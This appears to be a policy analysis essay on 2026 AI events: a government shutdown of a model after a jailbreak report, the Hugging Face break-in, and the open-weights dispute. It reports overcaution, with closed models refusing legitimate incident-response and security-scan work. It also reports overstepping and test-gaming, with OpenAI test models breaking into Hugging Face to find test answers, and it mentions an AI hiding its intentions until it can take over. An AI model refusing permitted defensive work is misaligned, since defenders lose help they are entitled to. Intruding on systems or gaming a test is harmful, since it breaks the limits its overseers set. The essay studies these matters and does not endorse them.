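Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. That figure covers one known method and is weak evidence of how well Fable would resist a new one. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would make the model less useful to defenders.

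The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for keeping the model offline until the new ones were ready is weaker. Besides building a better classifier, Anthropic had to promise the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and computing power for the government's tests.

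Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

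Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are accurate. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued on 12 June about something more specific than whether the threat was serious. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument, because somebody still has to decide which score justifies a shutdown, and the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to.

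### The cost of depending on a hosted model

Anthropic took Fable offline worldwide about nine hours after the government's first call, by its own account, and less than five hours after the written order. Meta could not have done this with Llama, because users had downloaded the model's weights and could run them on their own computers. If Amazon had found a way to make Fable carry out complete attacks, Anthropic could have stopped them the same day because the model was hosted.

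The shutdown also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American export control on a particular leading AI model. The law firm advised businesses to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents for connections to either model. Replacing Fable with another model wouldn't protect businesses with foreign staff if the government later put export controls on that one too.

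The order did limited damage because Fable was only three days old and Anthropic's other models still worked. A sudden order against a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive. Customers can prepare by testing their software with a second model, ideally from another company.

That helps less if the second company is also American. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". The order treated allies and adversaries alike, although Anthropic already blocked the adversaries. American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June. A Korean or French company could do nothing about this because it had no vote in American elections and no part in the talks.

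Zuckerberg warned about this kind of dependence in 2024. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department can switch off a company's own copy of an open-weight model, but they can't switch off an attacker's copy either. A provider can cut off attackers without cutting off customers only if it can tell them apart, and Fable's safeguards and the government's order both failed to separate the two.

### Is the United States now licensing AI models?

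President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which labs would give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days of early access, and the final version reduced this to 30. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but ten days after it was issued the government took Fable off the market.

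OpenAI was affected next. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news", and OpenAI objected that such an arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early July, news outlets reported that the administration had approved a full release. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the White House denied having approved or disapproved anything and maintained that its system was voluntary.

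The denial may be legally accurate, but it makes little practical difference. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its best product in an evening, and a company in that position will wait for the government's approval even if no law requires it.

Critics with quite different politics reached this conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

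The government's defenders can reply that Congress hasn't given the government a better tool, and that a dangerous model can do a lot of damage while legislators hold hearings. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same. The need to act quickly is a good reason for a temporary emergency order, but not for keeping the general rules secret two months later.

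The legal basis is also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress didn't write export law for models that the public uses through an API. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic nevertheless complied and negotiated. A challenge would have risked the government's goodwill while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that open hostility could have hindered that sale.

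On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Transformer also thinks that licensing may be necessary, but calls this version the worst one because it had no agreed thresholds and came after customers had started using the model. A proper law could require testing before release, written reasons and court review. Even that law might still have kept Fable off the market, depending on how it treated a jailbreak that reveals only capabilities other models also have.

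Motive is harder to judge without such rules. The law firm Steptoe reports that Ball couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security. Sacks, who had defended the order in June, later worried about the wider effect of such restrictions. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, he warned that other countries wouldn't follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

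## The Hugging Face break-in and the safeguards that blocked its defenders

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a hacking test they were taking.

Hugging Face's security team first tried using closed models to work out what the intruder had done, but the models refused much of the work. The team used a Chinese open-weight model instead, and supporters of open weights soon cited this as proof that defenders need models nobody else can restrict.

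### Why the closed models refused

Hugging Face wanted AI to help read its logs of the intruder's actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the team first sent the logs to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, code for exploiting software flaws, and traces of how the intruder controlled the machines it had taken over.

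Hugging Face didn't name the models at first. On 27 July it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Citing the timeline, Forlini reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) that the team had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". No percentage is given, so this could mean a third of the requests or nearly all of them.

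Hugging Face says the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". An investigator's request contains the attacker's commands, and an attacker might send the same ones. For example, someone whose break-in has stalled could paste in the commands and ask why the last one failed. The answer would help an investigator understand the attack, but it would also help the attacker fix it. The two requests differ in whose servers the log came from, and a classifier can't reliably learn that from the text. Asking the user to explain the situation doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker could lie. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 also claimed to be security professionals.

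Even partial refusals can ruin this kind of work. Suppose the team had sent 17,600 logged events in batches of 100, and the safeguards had blocked a quarter of the 176 requests. The timeline would be missing 4,400 events, probably the most important ones, because a classifier is most likely to block the clearest attack commands. Most of the intruder's actions failed, so the team had to find the relatively few that worked.

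Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* blames the Trump administration, which it says forced companies to limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. That is at most part of the explanation, because Anthropic had put broad hacking safeguards on Fable before the government intervened in June. The classifier Anthropic added before Fable's return on 1 July flagged harmless requests more often, but nobody has shown that this classifier blocked Hugging Face.

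Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), published four months before the break-in, analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models with safety training systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms. They refused most often on some of the most urgent tasks, such as analysing malware and making systems harder to attack. Students may word their requests less carefully than professionals, but these prompts are better evidence than prompts researchers invent because they came from people doing defensive work.

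*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also refused when the AI researcher Andrew Ng's team wanted a security scan of its own software. A provider has a better reason to refuse that request than Hugging Face's, because a scan can reveal flaws that nobody has exploited yet, while a log mostly records what an attacker already knows.

### How the team used GLM 5.2

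GLM 5.2 was the newest flagship model of the Beijing company Z.ai, which had released it in mid-June. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, cites a report that it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers and had AI agents go through the full log, which it first put at more than 17,000 events and later at 17,600 actions. The agents had four jobs:

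- reconstruct the order of events
- extract technical traces that would help to recognise the intruder elsewhere
- list the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that the intruder had touched
- separate real damage from decoys

Hugging Face says this took hours, when such work would usually take days.

Some accounts give GLM 5.2 more credit than this. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* does so in its headline and says the model "cleaned it up" after the breach, though it also says, more modestly, that the model helped to contain the intrusion. According to Hugging Face, its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, first flagged the break-in. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Quick analysis presumably helped the staff decide what to rebuild and replace. But Hugging Face hasn't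 said how much time its staff lost because of the refusals or whether the refusals allowed any further damage.

Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, on the company's own systems. If the team had sent a working access key to a hosted model, another company would have had a copy on its computers. With Fable, Anthropic would have kept that copy for 30 days. Hugging Face could make such copies useless by replacing the keys, but it needed the analysis to find out which keys the intruder had touched.

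This benefit mattered more because the model was Chinese. Using Z.ai's own API would have sent an American company's secrets to Beijing. Running the model locally doesn't remove every risk, though, since a model can contain hidden flaws wherever it runs.

### The argument for giving defenders open weights

Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to test it before an incident. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

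Others went further. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails", and that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. The chip maker NVIDIA turned the case into a general argument in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which can be set out in four steps:

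1. Serious attackers can get a capable model without working safeguards, whether they jailbreak a hosted one, alter an open-weight one or build their own.
2. Honest defenders follow the provider's rules, so the safeguards stop them.
3. Defenders have to work quickly during an attack and can't wait for a provider to make an exception.
4. Safeguards on hosted models therefore favour attackers, and defenders need capable models that they can run and change themselves.

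The second and third steps describe Hugging Face's experience well. The first is true of only some attackers. The state-sponsored hackers of 2025 used Claude, so Anthropic could cut off their access. Safeguards also deter amateurs who don't know how to jailbreak a model. A rule that stops many attackers and few defenders can be worth having even if the most skilled attackers get around it.

The fourth step also leaves out that once a company publishes a model's weights for defenders, attackers can use the model freely too. NVIDIA acknowledges that people can misuse open models, but replies that "those risks are not unique to open systems". That is true, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal for open and closed systems.

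Hugging Face needed a model that could read a long log accurately and wouldn't refuse to look at an attack. It didn't need the model that was best at breaking into computers. A model well short of the best may be good enough for this work, so the incident is a good reason to keep models like GLM 5.2 available, but a much weaker reason to publish the weights of something like Claude Mythos 5.

### Would vetted access have been enough?

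One reply is that Hugging Face could have avoided the refusals by arranging trusted access in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had been open since February, but Hugging Face wasn't a member when the attack began. If it had been, its team might have been able to use a suitable closed model from the start.

Membership in a programme for vetted defenders doesn't guarantee that a model will help, because that depends on how much the programme unlocks. In Anthropic's later test, the safeguards still blocked nearly all hacking tasks for the lowest tier of vetted defenders. The test is only a rough guide to whether they would block log reading, which is a different and less dangerous task.

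Vetting also has to happen before an attack. The attack on Hugging Face itself began on 11 July, according to Reuters as quoted by Platformer, and ended on 13 July, according to Forlini's timeline. Anthropic now aims to answer individual applicants to its lowest tier within two days. Even at that speed, a company that applied when the attack began would have got its answer at about the time the attack ended.

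Vetted access also doesn't keep stolen credentials inside the company, and the provider or a government can withdraw that access. If the attack had come two weeks earlier, Fable would have been offline for everyone because of the government's order.

But open weights also take preparation. Hugging Face works with models and had the computers and staff to set one up in a crisis. A small hospital probably has neither. It could rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, and that model might refuse less, but the hospital's logs would still go to an outside company, as they would with Claude. Vetted access to a hosted model is probably more realistic for an organisation like that, while a company with its own technical staff has good reason to prepare both vetted access and an open-weight model it can run itself.

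Providers could also offer investigators a service restricted in the same way as Anthropic's Claude Security. It could accept an attack log and return only a timeline and a list of affected accounts, which would be of little use to an attacker. This would reduce refusals, but the customer would still have to trust the provider with the log.

### The attacker was a closed lab's own model

On 16 July Hugging Face didn't know what had attacked it, and wrongly suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without restrictions. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers it uses on public products.

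The attacker had no safeguards because OpenAI had removed them for a test, not because anyone had downloaded the weights or found a jailbreak. The incident is therefore a weaker example of criminals ignoring rules that defenders obey, but it shows that closed weights don't protect the public from a lab's own mistakes.

Opponents of open weights can point out that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Those steps would have achieved little if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei has made this argument about open-weight models in general. Platformer adds that giving everyone a model as capable as Mythos could plausibly help hackers more than defenders.

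But control only helps if the company notices that something is wrong. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. By then the attack had been over for three days.

### What one incident can show

Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards can block urgent defensive work and that an open-weight model can do that work. It doesn't show how often either happens or how much the same model helps attackers, so it can't settle whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

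Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, calls for tests, designed with practitioners, of how well American and Chinese models help with attack and defence. One such test could give several security teams the same attack log. Some would use a hosted model with ordinary safeguards, some a hosted model with vetted access and some an open-weight model, and researchers would compare how long each team took and what it missed. Researchers would also have to give the open-weight model to skilled testers playing the attackers. Otherwise the results would almost inevitably favour openness, because the test would measure its benefits but not its harms.

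Sherman also argues that a US ban on Chinese models would have stopped an American company from defending its own networks. This slightly overstates a real drawback of such a ban. Hugging Face could still have done the analysis by hand or tried an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which was almost a year old and might not have done the job as well.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, began helping its staff use OpenAI's models for defence, and urged other defenders to apply to the programme. In OpenAI's announcement, Delangue welcomed the collaboration but called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", which a programme that selects its members can't provide. Hugging Face now has vetted access to closed models as well as experience running an open one.

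On 27 July, three days after signing an industry letter defending open weights, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops and shares open security tools. The Next Web counted 37 founding members, including Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Amazon was absent at the launch but appears in NVIDIA's later list of members. That list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Z.ai, although the alliance cites work done by Z.ai's model as its reason for existing.

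Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. NVIDIA wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and it sells chips to the many companies that would run them. But members are also contributing working tools. For example, Microsoft's tool uses several AI agents to find possible flaws, debate them and prove which ones an attacker could exploit. Such tools could help defenders whatever NVIDIA's motives, though a small organisation would still need a capable model and somebody to run it.

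The alliance is now a Linux Foundation project. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites comments on a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, promptly warn those affected and turn repeated failures into shared safeguards. After an attack like the one in July, the victim might learn sooner through SAFE whose models were responsible, but only if the lab had noticed the problem and was willing to report it. OpenAI isn't a member of the alliance.

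## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over open weights

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. The same day, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that it had analysed with a weaker Chinese open-weight model. Within days, US officials were discussing how to keep American companies from using Chinese models. Hundreds of companies objected, but Anthropic declined to join them.

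### Why Kimi K3 alarmed officials

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry tests at a much lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reports that only Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on one widely used combined score. Moonshot planned to publish the weights at the end of the month.

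In June the government had taken Fable offline with a single order to Anthropic, but it would not be able to do the same to Kimi K3 once people had the weights. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that national security officials were worried about the model's sophisticated coding abilities, open weights, low costs and lack of guardrails. White House officials also said that Moonshot had stolen the abilities of Anthropic's most powerful model through distillation, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

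Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials had considered in 2025:

- putting Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence
- publishing a security advisory to discourage companies from using Chinese models
- letting American companies host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
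- using the government's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left the White House, and Kimi K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the Chinese government might also restrict exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

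### The industry letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. They argued that a start-up or university can build on an open-weight model without training its own or paying top prices for every task. They also argued that many companies can adapt and host the same model, so they compete on price and the gains from AI don't all go to a few labs. Customers, they added, keep control of their data and can't get locked into one supplier.

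The signatories admitted that nobody can take back published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Fable's sudden shutdown had just shown how such reliance could affect customers. They wrote that open weights let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, and let defenders use tools as good as the attackers'.

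They asked the government to provide computing power for researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harms has the same weakness as the NTIA's 2024 plan, because the evidence may come too late to withdraw the weights.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American lab that didn't sign. In the reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei denied ever supporting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

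His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its people. It could do this with a secret model, so it makes no difference whether American companies use Chinese open weights. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may make this worse, but banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

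Amodei proposed three other measures. He said the United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He also said it should deter industrial-scale distillation. Finally, he proposed requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities.

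The testing proposal treats open and closed models alike, but it would probably affect them differently. If a closed model fails, its developer can add stricter classifiers or sell it only to vetted users. The developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent option, because users can remove the safeguards. If the model's underlying abilities are too dangerous, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on publishing its weights. Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's plans for openness in 2015, made a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei had left readers to "draw the obvious conclusion".

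That doesn't make Amodei's position dishonest. A rule that bans models based on their capabilities still allows most open-weight models, and developers can try to comply by leaving dangerous knowledge out of their models. But the rule's effect depends heavily on where the government sets the threshold, and Amodei didn't propose one.

### The dispute over distillation

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of exploiting American models, and the administration promised a crackdown (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The letter's signatories replied that distillation is an ordinary way to improve and test models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this defence the only surprising part of the letter.

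The signatories accept that unlawful copying is a problem and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with it, and Amodei says he wants the same. The two sides disagree more about who is entitled to complain. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that critics consider Anthropic poorly placed to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

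It is unclear how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. If the officials meant Claude Fable 5, Moonshot would have had little time to distill it, because Fable had been public for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, one contributor argues that distillation can replace only part of training and that the United States can't stop it completely. On this view, limiting China's access to American computing power would work better, because Chinese labs need it for the rest of training and to serve customers.

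Amodei thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. If he is right, stopping distillation would give defenders more time before models with similar abilities could be downloaded, and would also protect Anthropic's sales.

### Dean Ball's economic objection

Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objected to open-weight models on different grounds, calling them "inherently decelerationist". According to cloudmagazin (2026), he thinks open models get AI to people about as quickly as closed ones do but slow the improvement of the best AI, because investors won't pay for the next training run if a free competitor soon matches the result.

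Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1.5 billion a month in extra profit until a free model catches up. If that takes ten months, the new model earns $15 billion, and investors will pay for another. If it takes only three, the model earns $4.5 billion, and they probably won't. If every lab had such a short lead, there would soon be no leading models for open developers to catch up with.

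Investors have kept paying so far. Months after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic was still committed to very large spending on computing power, and its revenue was still growing, though more slowly. Customers also pay for reliability and support, which don't come with the weights. Ball's prediction could still come true if the gap narrows or investors lose patience.

Even if Ball is right, slower progress isn't necessarily bad. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" advanced AI. People who want more time for safety work might see slower progress as a point in favor of open weights. But a lab that can't rely on a long lead might release its next model sooner, with less testing.

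### Scott Alexander's advice to wait

Alexander is neutral on open weights. He expects they "probably won't be long-term sustainable", but advises people who worry about AI safety not to fight for a ban now. He thinks the public would much rather react to disasters than prepare for them, so campaigning early would use up political influence and still fail, while a first, limited disaster would persuade governments without any campaign.

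Waiting makes sense only if that first disaster is small enough to survive. Alexander thinks a hacking disaster would be, since people already get hacked every day and the government would act long before the internet collapsed. He thinks a bioterrorist attack probably would be too, because most attackers are incompetent. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero, and AI will presumably make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He doesn't think we would survive a first disaster caused by a superintelligent AI that wants to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it could win.

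He also sees value in open weights because they could determine whether people enter the age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He therefore thinks their supporters deserve a chance to show that good uses can keep bad ones in check.

His view has changed since 2015, when he feared that anyone with OpenAI's published work could run a leading lab. He now says he didn't know how much computing power and training would matter. Someone who downloads a model today can use it but can't easily build a better one.

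### What each side stood to gain

Forlini (2026) argued in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone opposing a ban had a business interest in preventing it. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate.

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Led the letter | It sells chips to everyone who runs open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less |
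| Replit, which builds coding tools on other companies' models | Signed | Cheaper models that it can customise |
| OpenAI | Signed late | It sells closed models and would gain from a ban on free competitors, but doesn't want officials deciding which models companies may offer |
| Anthropic | Opposed a ban but didn't sign | It sells closed models at high prices, and limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors |

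Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the same letter with a longer list of names, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The list is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because signing didn't commit anyone to publish a model. OpenAI and Google could support open weights in general and keep their best models closed. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October Sam Altman warned of a "coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models.

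David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic would have gained from a ban, but he publicly opposed one. His three measures still serve Anthropic's interests well. Both sides' motives are mixed enough that they don't help much in deciding who is right.

### Does scrutiny produce safeguards?

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where public scrutiny often improves security. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

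Open weights help researchers. The UK AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its own safety research needs access to weights. But it also found that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

Tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's testers at CAISI found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, though it seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open models.

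Scrutiny can therefore teach researchers about safeguards without making existing copies of a model safer. If a researcher discovers a better defence by studying GLM-5.2, Anthropic can add it to Claude for every customer and Z.ai can build it into its next model, but nobody can add it to the copies of GLM-5.2 that attackers already have.

### Does biology favour attackers more?

The signatories' argument about defence is almost entirely about hacking, where the same model can find a flaw, write a fix and test it. A software company can then send the fix to millions of machines.

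Amodei's main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it could take years even in the best case, because people have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Giving every hospital the same model wouldn't remove most of those steps. The signatories could therefore be right about hacking while Amodei is right about biology.

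Alexander agrees that bioterrorism is scarier than hacking but puts more weight on how badly attackers have done so far. Classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person, so a small improvement in an attacker's skill might mean one more death. His argument is weaker for contagious viruses, because a single successful attack could start a pandemic. Past failures are also less reassuring if attackers failed because they lacked knowledge, which a model can supply.

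*When is it important that open weight models aren't released* takes the less common position that releasing models that could help with biological and similar weapons might reduce the larger danger of far more powerful AI escaping human control. Release could speed up safety research and make the public aware of what AI can do. This may be true, but it means accepting a fairly direct risk to many people for a benefit that is much harder to predict.

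### Can one country's ban work?

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* called an outright US ban nearly impossible to enforce, because anyone can download the weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that enforcement is more feasible, because most companies get models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four. A ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't want them, though it couldn't reach users and hosting companies abroad.

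Whether a ban would work depends on its purpose. It could stop American businesses from becoming dependent on Chinese models, because those businesses obey the law. It would do little to stop a hacker abroad from attacking American companies. Even the Entity List has limits. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own computers when the model's developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was already on the list.

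*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes giving developers access to the American market only if their models pass safety tests. This would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate if it earned much from American customers. But IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used. The threat of losing customers who don't pay is weak, although it will grow stronger if Chinese developers start charging large users.

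The Chinese government, unlike the American government, could stop Chinese labs from publishing dangerous weights. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree at least to measures against biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too.

### How far behind are open models?

If open models stay well behind closed ones, defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before attackers can download an equivalent. In late 2026, estimates of this lag ranged from about three to seven months.

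*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

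The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open model. Measurements taken just after a release are therefore lower than those taken just before the next one.

*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the group's own index of general ability and lists open models' average lag behind closed ones as about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index. It found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open model, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

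The UK institute tested hacking ability directly in July. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model four months older, and on the network attack it matched one almost seven months older. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations and a model can get stuck for reasons other than a lack of hacking skill. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

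| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |

These figures depend partly on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that some models had seen the public questions in training. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released, so the lag behind the best existing models could be longer.

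An average can also hide a dangerous ability that arrives early. A joint report by the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites an American developer's September finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general sale five months earlier. The chairs add that anyone can remove the Z.ai model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

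### What a few months' lead is worth

Suppose that defenders get a new closed model, find 10,000 flaws with it and fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. After three months, when an open model catches up, 5,000 flaws are still there. After six months, 2,500 are. The share left is

share still open = 0.5^(lead ÷ time needed to fix half)

| Lead | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
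|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 84% |
| 6 months | 25% | 71% |
| 9 months | 12.5% | 59% |

Three extra months of lead help a lot when defenders fix flaws quickly but much less when they fix them slowly. In this formula, fixing flaws twice as fast helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. This matters because defenders can hire people to fix flaws but have no control over when a Chinese lab publishes its next model.

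The three-month rate is optimistic for open-source software, whose maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox repairs that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Since an attacker needs only one flaw, halving the number may not halve the danger.

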